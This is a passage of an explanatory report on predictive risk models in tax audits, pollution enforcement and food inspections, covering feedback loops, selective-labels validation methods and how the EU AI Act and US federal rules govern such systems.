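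The shift away from cheap audits may already have weakened. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reported that the extra tax the IRS proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025, while the figure for field audits had fallen from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion. These totals cover all mail audits, so they don't show that EITC audits recovered. But *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

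The IRS also faces pressure to return to the old target. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reported that the estimated share of refundable credits paid wrongly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. That does not show that fewer audits caused the rise. The IRS does not appear to have published results from either pilot or a new estimate of the racial gap.

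### Any error, or a large one?

Even when an agency targets all unpaid tax, it can predict either whether a return contains an error or how large the error is. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $300 error and another has a 30% chance of a $10,000 error. A classification model, which predicts whether there is an error, ranks the first return higher. A regression model, which predicts the amount, ranks the second higher because its expected error is $3,000, compared with $270 for the first.

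Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two approaches using the IRS's random audits from 2010 to 2014. In those audits, the chance that a return understated tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was highest among the top tenth of earners. In its ordinary audits in 2014, however, the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than everyone except people with incomes close to $1 million.

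More flexible machine-learning classifiers picked out incorrect returns more accurately than simpler ones, but they made the mismatch worse by moving audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Switching to regression moved audits strongly towards high-income people and found significantly more unpaid tax. The audits were then distributed much as they would be by an imaginary auditor who knew the true amount of unpaid tax on every return.

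Black and colleagues also tried correcting the classification model with standard fairness methods, such as requiring it to catch the same share of misreporters in each income group. These methods reduced some of the differences but lost a lot of revenue. Requiring audit rates to rise with income lost much less. Regression did better than either approach, because its audit rates rose with income in roughly the same way and it brought in more revenue than an unconstrained classification model.

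Predicting the size of credit overclaims instead of their probability would not have fixed the racial gap among EITC claimants, however. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice caused the gap. Leaving out the other kinds of unpaid tax did matter.

Taking audit costs into account can undo the benefit of predicting how much tax is owed. When Black and colleagues chose audits by the return on each dollar of examiners' time, nearly all of them fell on lower-income people. But Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median income. Black and colleagues counted only examiners' time and the tax found in the audit itself, and looked for the individual tax returns with the best ratio. Boning and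 colleagues used the IRS's full accounting records to estimate the return for whole income groups. An agency that uses the narrower measure will probably audit too many poor people, even if its goal is to get the highest return on its spending.

### Which water polluters count

A similar choice arose when the EPA set out to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with water-pollution permits between 2019 and 2022. In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (2021), Benami, Whitaker and colleagues built prototype models to see which sites they would flag under such a target. The data came mainly from discharge reports that sites themselves file, usually once a month, so inspectors' choices had little effect on it.

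A site gets the label if it exceeds a limit by any amount four times in two quarters. Two breaches are also enough if each is at least 40% over the limit for ordinary pollutants such as nitrogen, or 20% for toxic ones. The label doesn't otherwise depend on the size of the breach. Among sites that got the label for breaking nitrogen limits, the less polluting half of those with individual permits accounted for only 1.8% of the total excess, measured as a percentage of each limit. One site accounted for about 40%.

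Benami and colleagues trained two random forests on the same 27 variables, one to predict whether a site would get the label and the other to predict how far it would exceed its limits, with toxic pollutants counting double. Each model flagged 1,392 sites, but only about half were on both lists.

| Sites flagged | By predicted label | By predicted size of excess |
|---|---|---|
| Share that got the label | 97% | 87% |
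| Average excess over limits | 116% | 210% |
| Average minority share of local residents | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | about 400 | nearly 700 |

Predicting the label sent attention to smaller polluters in more rural, whiter areas. The difference in minority share, about two percentage points, is statistically significant but small compared with the gaps in tax audits. Local incomes did not differ. The model that predicted amounts was unreliable for the most extreme polluters, and the percentage over a limit is only a rough guide to harm because the same excess does more damage in some rivers than in others.

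The initiative's scope made at least as much difference. It covered sites with individual permits, which a state writes for one site, but not the 37,804 sites with general permits, which cover a whole class of similar sites. States often choose between the two for historical reasons, and neighbouring Virginia and North Carolina treat similar sewage plants differently. On average, minority residents made up 24% of the population around the excluded sites and about 19% around the included ones. Including every site would have raised the programme's average to about 22%.

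The target also gave the EPA an easy way to meet it without making water cleaner. More than half of the individual permits with the label had it because of missing reports. If those sites were otherwise within their limits, the EPA could cut the rate sharply just by getting them to file. Benami and colleagues add that many people believe missing reports hide other problems.

### When the label describes the inspector

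Inspection reports depend on the inspector as well as the place inspected. Suppose a strict inspector notices 90% of serious violations and works in the north of a city, while a lenient one notices 30% and works in the south. If 30% of northern restaurants and 60% of southern ones have a serious violation, the records will show one at 27% of northern restaurants and 18% of southern ones. A model trained on these records will rank northern restaurants as riskier, although southern ones are twice as likely to have a serious violation.

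Chicago, for example, has a few dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food businesses, and in 2015 it began using a model to decide which to visit first. The model predicted critical violations, the kind most likely to make people ill. In a two-month test, the city compared the order in which inspectors had visited restaurants with the model's order. It calculated that inspectors would have found critical violations 7.5 days earlier on average if they had followed the model's order.

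Chicago published the data and code for its food inspection forecasting model, so outsiders could check them. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) found in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that the inspector's identity was an important predictor. The model grouped inspectors and used the group in its forecast. A restaurant could therefore move up the list because a strict inspector was due to visit it.

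This also makes the 7.5-day gain hard to interpret. If the model schedules strict inspectors' visits earlier, the city will record violations sooner even if the restaurants visited first are no dirtier than the rest. Some of the gain may come from finding dirtier restaurants sooner, but the test cannot separate that from the effect of scheduling strict inspectors first.

Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* that the model treated inspections differently depending on the inspector, and that some parts of the city gained more from it than others. They tried four ways of retraining the model and two ways of changing how it scheduled visits, and the scheduling changes worked better.

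Leaving the inspector out of the model would not solve the problem, because a restaurant's location could then stand in for the inspector who usually works there. A better approach is to estimate each inspector's strictness and then score every restaurant as if the same inspector were visiting. That requires inspectors to have worked in comparable places. If the two inspectors in the example swapped areas for a while, the strict one would record violations at 27% of northern restaurants and 54% of southern ones, and the lenient one at 9% and 18%. Both inspectors' records would then show twice the violation rate in the south. Without such swaps, an agency can't tell whether a district has more violations or a stricter inspector, and a feedback loop can reinforce a wrong conclusion.

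### Why agencies choose these targets

Agencies often choose a narrow target for practical reasons, most obviously cost. At an event held by the think tank Brookings (2026), a former IRS official said that the agency had cut back on audits of complex returns before it received extra funding in 2022. This shifted the mix of audits towards low-income people, whose audits are easier and can be done by post. Black and colleagues report that the number of examiners doing mail audits fell by 15% from 2010 to 2019, while the number doing in-person audits, which the IRS uses more for high earners, fell by 25% to 40%.

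Politics and the law also affect whom the IRS audits. Its heavy auditing of EITC claimants began with a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, so it must audit some EITC returns at random. But Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other unpaid tax in its ordinary audits. That priority is therefore easier to change than a legal requirement would be.

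Checking credits also lets the IRS stop a wrong payment before it goes out. It does about two-thirds of its audits of EITC claimants before it pays the refund. But an honest family may then wait months for money it needs for rent.

Some agencies also prefer to predict whether a violation exists because they reasonably want to avoid bothering people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulations, the choice of target made little difference to how often EITC claimants with no unpaid tax were selected. They accounted for 10.9% of the returns chosen for predicted credit overclaims and 9.8% of those chosen for predicted total unpaid tax. An audit would still require more paperwork from an honest business owner than from an honest parent.

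Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that people generally report their taxes much more accurately after a face-to-face audit, whereas the cheaper mail audits sometimes make later reporting less accurate. If the IRS chose its targets by the cost of each audit, its figures would not include that loss.

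## How can a model be validated when it shapes its own test data?

Developers normally validate a model by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Because of the selective labels problem, an enforcement agency can do this only for cases it inspected, and after launch the model will have picked most of those. Several methods address this problem, but each depends on an assumption that can fail, so an agency will usually need more than one.

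### What inspection records measure

Let X stand for everything the agency has on file about a site. Y is 1 if the site is breaking the rules and 0 if it isn't, and D is 1 if somebody inspected it. The agency wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a site with that file is in violation. Its records give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same chance among the sites inspectors visited. The two are related as follows:

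P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

The last term is the violation rate at uninspected sites, which the records do not contain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely a violation is among cases that a person already thought worth checking. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which gave this difficulty its name, uses the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have returned. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites medical work from 1983 on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

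Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 sites, of which 1,000 are in violation, and makes 500 inspections a year.

| Type of site | Sites | In violation | Model's score | Inspections | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories with a recent violation | 400 | 180 | 45% | 400 | 180 |
| Other factories | 1,600 | 320 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Metal-plating workshops | 800 | 400 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| All other sites | 7,200 | 100 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
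| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 500 | 200 |

The scores for factories are exactly right, and the hit rate is 40%, four times the violation rate across all sites. A developer who checked the model against the year's inspections would find nothing wrong, because nobody visits the plating workshops, half of which are in violation. If the regulator had made all 500 visits to plating workshops, it would have found about 250 violations instead of 200.

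A score of 1% could easily come from old records. Inspectors might have visited one workshop in 50 and found violations at half of those. If the developers counted the unvisited workshops as compliant, the data would show violations at 1% of workshops. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the same mistake in medicine, where hospital data list patients without a laboratory test as healthy. A model trained on such data can underestimate illness in groups that doctors test less.

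Retraining may make the blind spot worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on the cases it selected can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow, even if nobody reacts to the forecasts. Their proof uses a small example, adapted here to inspections. Suppose 90 sites are type A and 10 are type B, and all are in violation. The model has one setting, which raises type B's score by as much as it lowers type A's.

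With results for all 100 sites, the developers would put the setting at zero and both types would score 50%. But if type B starts with a slightly higher score, inspectors visit only type B. They find a violation every time, so retraining raises the setting to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, type B scores 95% and type A 5%. The forecasts for inspected sites look excellent, but inspectors never visit 90 of the 100 violators.

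### Random inspections outside the model's control

The most reliable remedy is to inspect some sites drawn at random from the whole list, whatever their risk scores. The violation rate in this sample will match the rate across all sites, apart from random error.

If 10% of sites violate, an estimate from n random inspections has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), and its margin of error is about twice that. Inspectors find an average of 0.1 violations per random visit and 0.4 per visit chosen by the model, so they find 0.3 fewer violations on average each time a random visit replaces one chosen by the model.

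| Random inspections | Margin of error | Detected violations forgone | Plating workshops in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 8 points | 15 | 4 |
| 100 | about 6 points | 30 | 8 |
| 200 | about 4 points | 60 | 16 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many visits. A sample of 200 visits would include about 16 plating workshops, eight of them in violation, a pattern an analyst would probably notice. A sample of 50 would include about four, two of them in violation, which an analyst could mistake for chance. Fifty visits a year for four years would give the same precision as 200 in one year if the violation rate held steady.

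The third column probably overstates how many detected violations an agency would lose by making some inspections random, because the agency would give up its lowest-ranked visits first. In the example, those visits are to factories with a 20% violation rate, so 50 random inspections would reduce detected violations by about five instead of 15, and 200 would reduce them by about 45.

Small random samples are least reliable for estimating how many violations the agency misses. Suppose the agency adds random visits to its usual 500, which find 200 violations. If 200 random visits found violations at a 10% rate, the estimated total would be between about 580 and 1,420, so the usual visits would be finding between 14% and 34% of all violations. With 50 random visits and the same rate, that share could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

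Small groups need to be sampled separately. In an example from *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing methods for releasing data, using simple random sampling to collect 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of a population would mean screening about 25,000 people. If the agency already knows which sites belong to a small group, it can draw a fixed number of them and weight the results afterwards.

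An agency can also limit the burden on compliant sites. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, use the model's forecasts for types of case with enough past results and explore some of the remaining types in every round, while limiting the share of false alarms. In tests on income and credit data, exploration reduced accuracy only slightly. For the regulator above, 60% of targeted visits and 90% of random ones find nothing, so a rule that no more than 66% of all visits may find nothing would allow about 100 random visits in 500.

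Random sampling can still fail in practice, because staff may swap an inconvenient site for an easier one or hurry through a visit they expect to be pointless. They may also look harder at sites they think the model flagged. Kannan and colleagues, who reviewed Chicago's food inspection model, point out that inspectors do not see a restaurant's score but may guess from its early place in the schedule that it was flagged. The agency should therefore mix random visits in with the others and not mark them as random. Even then, the sample measures only the violations that inspectors can detect, which is why the IRS adjusts the results of its random audits upwards for income its examiners miss.

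### Weighting by the chance of inspection

If every site has a known chance of a visit, the agency can also validate the model with its ordinary inspections. It weights each result by the inverse of that chance, as in the IRS simulations. This takes no extra visits, but the estimates are less precise when some chances are very small. Chang and Wiens note that their variance grows roughly with 1 / (η(1 − η)), where η is the smallest chance. Cutting the smallest chance from 10% to 1% could raise the variance about ninefold.

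Weighting cannot help with sites that had no chance of a visit, such as the plating workshops. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unreasonable, in most selective labels problems, to assume that every case has some chance of being selected, because decision-makers often all agree about certain kinds of case.

Weighting is also risky when people chose which sites to inspect and an analyst later estimates each site's chance of inspection from the files. If inspectors visited some sites because of unrecorded complaints, weighting will treat those sites as typical of others with similar files and overestimate violations. The test of the hazardous-waste model on old records had the same weakness. A lottery run by the agency avoids this error because the agency sets the chances of inspection itself.

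De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to fill in missing outcomes. Where staff almost always pass over a type of case, developers train the model with those cases recorded as negative. The researchers tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which referrals to investigate. It made little difference on the real data but helped on a partly artificial version, in which a model trained only on investigated cases performed badly on cases that workers had confidently and correctly screened out.

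This would be a dangerous shortcut for an inspectorate, because staff may all avoid plating workshops out of habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work, but they suggest looking for cases that the model scores highly and staff consistently ignore. Either the model or the staff must be wrong about those cases, and visiting a few of them at random would show which.

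### Comparing inspectors who choose differently

Staff often disagree about which sites to inspect, and their disagreement is informative. Suppose an agency divides 2,000 similar sites at random between two inspectors. Inspector A visits 100 of her 1,000 sites and finds 40 violations, while Inspector B visits 300 of his and finds 60.

One method that uses this, called contraction, comes from research on bail. An analyst takes the 300 sites B visited, where the results are already known, ranks them by the model's score and keeps the top 100. If those 100 include 45 violations, the model has done better than A with the same number of visits. The test can only reorder sites that B chose, so it can't show how well the model would do at sites neither inspector visited.

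Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, go further and derive conditions under which such data determine the violation rate across all sites, including unvisited ones. With two inspectors, their formula divides the difference in finds by the difference in visits, which here gives (60 − 40) / (300 − 100), or 10%.

The 10% estimate is right only if any unrecorded information that makes B readier than A to visit a site is unrelated to the site's true risk. That would mean B's 200 extra visits went to sites of average risk. If B simply worked further down the same list as A, the sites he left out would be safer than those he added, and the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 13%. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and they also derive ranges for when those conditions fail. B's finds show that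 at least 6% of his sites are in violation, and if all 700 unvisited sites were too, the rate would be 76%. A's record alone would give a range of 4% to 94%.

The method also suits courts better than inspectorates, because the inspector affects whether an inspection finds a violation, while the judge who released a defendant does not affect whether he returns to court. In Chicago's training data, the share of visits that found a critical violation ranged from 2.4% for one group of inspectors to 40.6% for another. Kannan and colleagues could not tell how much of this difference came from the inspectors' strictness and how much from the restaurants. An agency would have to measure strictness, for example by having inspectors swap areas, before comparing how they choose what to inspect.

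### What bounds can establish

Without assumptions about the uninspected sites, the records can only narrow the true violation rate to a range. The regulator in the first table found 200 violations and left 9,500 sites uninspected, so the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

A modest assumption can narrow this uncertainty. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how far unselected cases may differ from selected ones with the same recorded characteristics, then calculates the best and worst performance consistent with that limit. Of the 1,600 factories without a recent violation, inspectors visited 100 and found violations at 20% of them. If the rate at the other 1,500 is within ten percentage points of that, between 170 and 470 of the 1,600 are in violation, a range that includes the true number,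 320.

Because the limit is a judgement, it helps to calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. For the regulator's ranking of the two kinds of factory to be wrong, the unvisited ones without a recent violation would need a violation rate of about 47% instead of 20%. An experienced inspector can judge whether that is plausible. The same calculation can't be done for the plating workshops, because there is no inspected group to start from.

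In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether another rule would be more accurate for two groups of people without widening the gap between the groups' selection rates, a question that matters for discrimination law. Their method assumes that the current rule is right about every case whose outcome is missing. If an alternative is still more accurate under that assumption, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

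Suppose the current rule treats 100 sites of one type as safe, but inspectors visited 60 of them and found violations at 55. Even if the other 40 sites are all clean, the rule is wrong about 55 sites and right about 45, so treating that type as risky would be more accurate. If inspectors had visited only 20 sites and found violations at 18, the current rule could still be right about 82 of the 100, and the results would not show which rule is more accurate. An agency that inspects 5% of its sites will therefore seldom be able to reject its current rule this way.

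The result also requires inspected cases of every type, including both violations and clean results. Liu and colleagues obtain exact answers only under conditions like those for weighting, where the files record what determined who was inspected and everyone had a real chance of being inspected. The October draft is preliminary, and the software is still in development.

Bounds can also improve the model itself. Valdrighi and colleagues train it on observed results where they exist and on the worst case within a plausible range where they don't. They prove that the retrained model stays within a limited distance of the one complete data would produce, and that this limit shrinks as the range narrows or inspectors visit more cases. In a simulated lending market, their method performed nearly as well as a model trained on complete data.

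### Split trials of model against staff

An agency can test whether a model improves on current practice by randomly assigning cases to two groups and showing staff the model's scores in only one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes this design for decisions that the law requires a person to make. The trial can give an exact comparison even though many outcomes stay unknown.

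Suppose the 10,000 sites are split at random into two halves, and inspectors make 250 visits in each, using the scores in only one. They find 100 violations with scores and 60 without. Nobody knows how many violations either half contains, but random assignment makes the numbers equal on average. If each half contains 500, inspectors missed 400 with scores and 440 without. If each contains 900, they missed 800 with scores and 840 without, so the difference is still 40.

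D'Amour's commentary on this work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), sets out its assumptions. The outcome must depend only on the decision, not on whether a person or a model prompted it. This assumption fails if inspectors search harder at sites with high scores. The decision in one case must also not affect the outcome in another. This fails if a patrol pushes robbers into the comparison area, or if an inspection frightens the factory next door into complying. Assigning whole districts reduces this spillover but leaves fewer units to compare, which increases random error.

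A split trial measures only how well the model performs relative to staff. In the United States, the model did better than staff at choosing hazardous-waste sites, but the trial could not show how many violations both lists missed. A trial's result also depends on whether staff carry out the model's choices, as the Senegal audits showed. If neither the model nor staff would ever choose a plating workshop, one could still clearly outperform the other while the workshops remained uninspected.

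### Measuring violations without inspectors

Some violations leave traces that an agency can measure regardless of where its inspectors have been. In February and March 2023, researchers ran a satellite system to detect manure spread on fields in Wisconsin. The state's environmental regulator and an advocacy group, the Environmental Law and Policy Center, each checked the system's detections on the ground. According to Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, the regulator and the group found similar accuracy. The group's volunteers drove about 4,300 miles, and 77% of the locations they visited were visible from public roads.

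Two organisations with different interests make a better check than one. But the trial also showed that spreading can be harmful without being illegal. The law restricts winter spreading by farms with at least 1,000 animal units, a measure of herd size, and only in certain months. The rules did not cover 82% of the spreading the regulator confirmed. A regulator that judged its model against satellite detections would count many farms as missed violators when they had broken no law.

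The system's coverage was also limited. It mostly scanned areas within a few kilometres of large farms that already had permits, so an unknown site elsewhere would rarely appear in the images. Clouds can hide a field, and a river sensor detects only the pollutants it was built for. Victim surveys also miss some crimes, such as drug possession.

An independent measure can help even when it gives only a total. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) used a known cancer rate to improve forecasts for women who had not been tested. Among 54,746 younger women in the UK, 51% had a mammogram, and about 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer over ten years. If 2% of all the women would develop it, the rate among the untested must be about 1%. The paper lists government inspections and tax audits among the fields that also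 have missing outcome data. For the regulator, a reliable overall violation rate of 10% would imply that about 800 of the 9,500 uninspected sites are in violation, though it would not show which ones.

### What to track after launch

No single figure is enough once a model is in use, and the feedback loop distorts some figures more than others.

| Measure | Where it comes from | Can the loop corrupt it? |
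|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Targeted inspections | Yes |
| Estimated share of all violations found | Finds divided by the total estimated from random inspections | Only slightly, if the sample stays random |
| Concentration of inspections | Log of visits | No, but it cannot show whether the concentration is justified |
| Change in violations | Repeated random samples or independent measurement | No, if the method stays the same |
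| Results for groups | Visit logs, finds and random samples | Finds yes, visit rates no |

The hit rate is the easiest measure to collect and the most misleading. Inspectors can raise it by returning to sites whose faults they already know. It also falls when deterrence works, as in the regulator example, where inspections halved the violation rate and made an accurate forecast appear wrong.

Comparing hit rates between programmes is no more reliable. Chicago also tried FINDER, a system that used search and location data from Google users to spot restaurants that might be making people ill. Kannan and colleagues report that inspectors found violations at 52.3% of the places FINDER flagged, against 22.7% for routine inspections. But FINDER led to 132 inspections, while the routine programme made 9,495, so FINDER inspections found about 70 unsafe restaurants and routine ones found more than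 2,100.

To judge whether visits are too concentrated, an agency should compare each type of site's share of visits with its share of violations in the random sample. In the example, factories with a recent violation receive 80% of the visits but account for 18% of the violations in that sample. Targeting is meant to produce some imbalance, but it would be a warning sign if a type's share of visits kept rising while its share of violations in the random sample stayed flat.

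Small samples make changes in violation rates hard to detect. With 200 random visits a year, a fall from 10% to 8% is well within the margin of error for the difference, about six points. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 3,200 visits a year, so most agencies would have to pool several years or find an independent measure. Even a clear fall would not show that the model caused it. After Chicago introduced its model in 2015, hit rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections, although earlier detection should have reduced the violations found through complaints. Better training or changes among the restaurants could explain the rise. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) suggests inspector turnover as another possible explanation.

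An agency can use its logs to compare how often it inspects each group, since inspection rates don't depend on outcomes. But *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against measuring the accuracy of decisions only among the selected cases. Suppose officers search members of one group on slight suspicion and members of another only on strong evidence. Searches of the first group will find something less often, and a model trained on finds per search will rate that group as lower risk, even if both groups carry illegal items equally often. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) calls this bias reversal. A model trained on the number of finds would instead send more officers to the group already searched most.

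### From silent running to re-testing

Testing should start before anyone acts on the scores. A test on old records can rule out a bad model, but passing it is not enough to approve one. The test of Chicago's model reordered two months of past visits, from September and October, and assumed that a restaurant cited on one day would have been cited on any other. That assumption was doubtful because Kannan and colleagues found that temperature violations were more common in summer. The test also provides little evidence of how the model would perform in July.

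The next stage is silent running, in which the model scores every site for a full year while staff choose inspections as usual, without seeing the scores. The agency also makes a set number of random visits. At the end of the year it can check the scores against both sets of results, but the check will be incomplete. If staff happened to visit 150 of the model's top 500 sites and found 75 violations, the full list could contain anywhere from 75 to 425. D'Amour explains that this range depends on how many of the model's chosen sites staff did not visit, and that results from a second group of staff who choose differently can narrow it.

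Silent running also exposes practical faults. In Wisconsin, the researchers spent December and January sending trial detections to both organisations so they could fix the delivery and checking procedures before the real test in February.

If the model passes, a few randomly chosen offices should start using the scores while the others continue without them. The others can then join in random order, as in the planned Clean Air Act trial. This stage needs more visits than agencies tend to expect. With 250 visits per group, the difference between hit rates of 40% and 30% is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 35% takes about 1,500 visits per group.

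After the rollout, the agency should continue two small sets of inspections, one of sites drawn at random and one of sites staff choose without seeing the scores. It should score the random sites with the current model before adding their results to the training data, so that the model is tested on results it wasn't trained on. It should repeat this test every year and after every retraining.

A model also needs a new test when the law changes. Chicago replaced its food code in July 2018, which changed the categories the model had learned to predict. Inspectors visit some restaurants only every year or two, so Kannan and colleagues doubted that one year of results under the new code would be enough for retraining. They suggested matching old violation codes to new ones and using the latest year of results to check the model.

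### When to withdraw a model

The agency should write down its conditions for withdrawing the model before launch, when nobody yet has a success to defend. A lower hit rate alone should not be a condition, because deterrence can cause it. The agency should withdraw the model if, in two successive tests, staff using it find no more violations than staff working without it. It should require two tests because one poor result could be chance.

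If random inspections show that a type of site the model ranks low violates the rules as often as sites it ranks high, the agency should also suspend the scores for that type immediately and correct the model. If the next random sample shows the same problem, the agency should withdraw the whole model. It should tolerate less error where a mistake leads to a street search than where it leads to an hour of paperwork.

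An agency should also stop using a model that it can no longer test. Random samples are easy to cut when money is short, as the IRS's shrinking sample shows, and without one the agency can only judge the model by the cases the model picked. To stop using the model, the agency needs staff who can still choose cases themselves, and choosing some inspections without scores keeps them in practice.

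## Who can check, limit or stop such a system?

An agency can set good conditions for withdrawing a model and then ignore them. The law determines whether anyone else can intervene. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom put few limits on forecasts about places, tax returns or factories. The strictest rules cover predictions about individual people.

### What the EU bans and what it leaves alone

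Since February 2025 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

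The think tank Future of Privacy Forum concludes in *Red lines under the EU AI Act* that the Act's ban does not entirely prohibit crime forecasting. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission excludes predictions about crime locations from the ban unless somebody uses the location data to profile a person. Police may therefore use a map that marks a street as risky, but it would be profiling if software rated a resident as a likely offender because she lived there.

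Agencies may use systems in the "high-risk" category, which is below the ban, if the systems meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The category includes police tools that profile individuals, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude location mapping. In one of the draft's examples, police use a system to rate the terrorism threat in a district of government buildings. The system is not high-risk because the same rating applies to everyone there. *Law Enforcement*, a Commission page of worked examples, likewise excludes predictive crime maps as long as they do not profile individuals.

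This approach depends on whom a forecast describes, not on who is searched because of it. Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice*, a 2025 report from European civil society groups, argues that location-based systems also lead to racial and socio-economic profiling. The Oakland simulation supports this argument, because its purely place-based forecast targeted Black residents more than white ones.

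Tax authorities' systems also mostly fall outside the high-risk law enforcement category. Under the draft guidelines, a system that a tax or customs authority uses only for administrative work is not in this category, but one it also uses to detect crimes is high-risk if it profiles people. The boundary between administrative and criminal matters can be hard to find, since EU courts consider the nature of an offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how national law classifies the offence.

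| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Prediction of a person's offending from profiling alone | Banned |
| Prediction of a person's offending that also uses verifiable facts about past crime | High-risk |
| Map of likely crime locations | Neither, unless it profiles individuals |
| Score for choosing administrative tax audits | Neither |
| Score for choosing which companies to inspect | Normally neither |

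The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force with an existing profiling tool could therefore have until then to comply.

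### What the feedback-loop rule would require

One of the postponed duties, in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, addresses feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and mitigate any loops that remain. The rule would probably not apply to PredPol's maps, the IRS's audit scores or the EPA's hazardous-waste model if they were used in the EU.

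The rule could apply to a police tool that scores known offenders and is retrained each year on new arrests. To comply, the developer would first need to separate arrests that followed a victim's report from arrests made because the score led officers to watch someone. It could then remove the second group or give it less weight, and run a simulation to see how far the scores still drift.

A regulator could use the urn model as a guide and ask a developer for a table like the one for areas A and B, showing how far the developer's system drifts with the mix of records the police actually hold. This would give "as far as possible" a practical meaning. If leaving out drug possession arrests halved the drift and reduced accuracy only slightly, the developer would struggle to justify keeping them.

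The rule may not cover a formula like PredPol's, which can keep fixed settings while taking in new crime records every day. Such a system learns nothing in the narrow sense, so it is unclear whether it "continues to learn", but the feedback loop still operates. Retraining may also escape review. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer had not planned in the original assessment, so planned annual retraining would not count.

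Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the rule covers how a system is developed, while the feedback loop depends on patrol decisions made by the police. A software company that never sees the patrol logs cannot tell which arrests its scores led to, so police forces would have to agree to share those logs when they buy the product.

For systems outside the high-risk category, the 2026 amendments allow agencies to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but they do not require anyone to check for bias. The amended Act also lets equality and other rights bodies obtain documents that agencies and developers keep under it, but an ordinary crime map will have few such documents.

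### What American federal reviewers can compel

The United States has no comparable law. Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them. According to ML Strategies (2025), a policy consultancy, the memorandum replaced several risk levels with one category, "high-impact AI". Agencies must test these systems before deployment and carry out impact assessments. If an agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, OMB requires it to stop using the system.

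The definition of high-impact AI leaves agencies room to argue that their systems fall outside it. According to the law firm HWG, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and the memorandum gives fewer examples than the guidance it replaced. An agency might say that an audit score only suggests which tax returns to examine and that an examiner makes the decision. The EU's draft guidelines rule out that argument on the grounds that adding a human does not change a system's purpose.

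The law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* that an agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements, though the agency must make the waiver public. This officer is the official best placed to halt a system. The federal rules do not bind city or state police, and a later administration can replace them, as the Trump administration did with its predecessor's.

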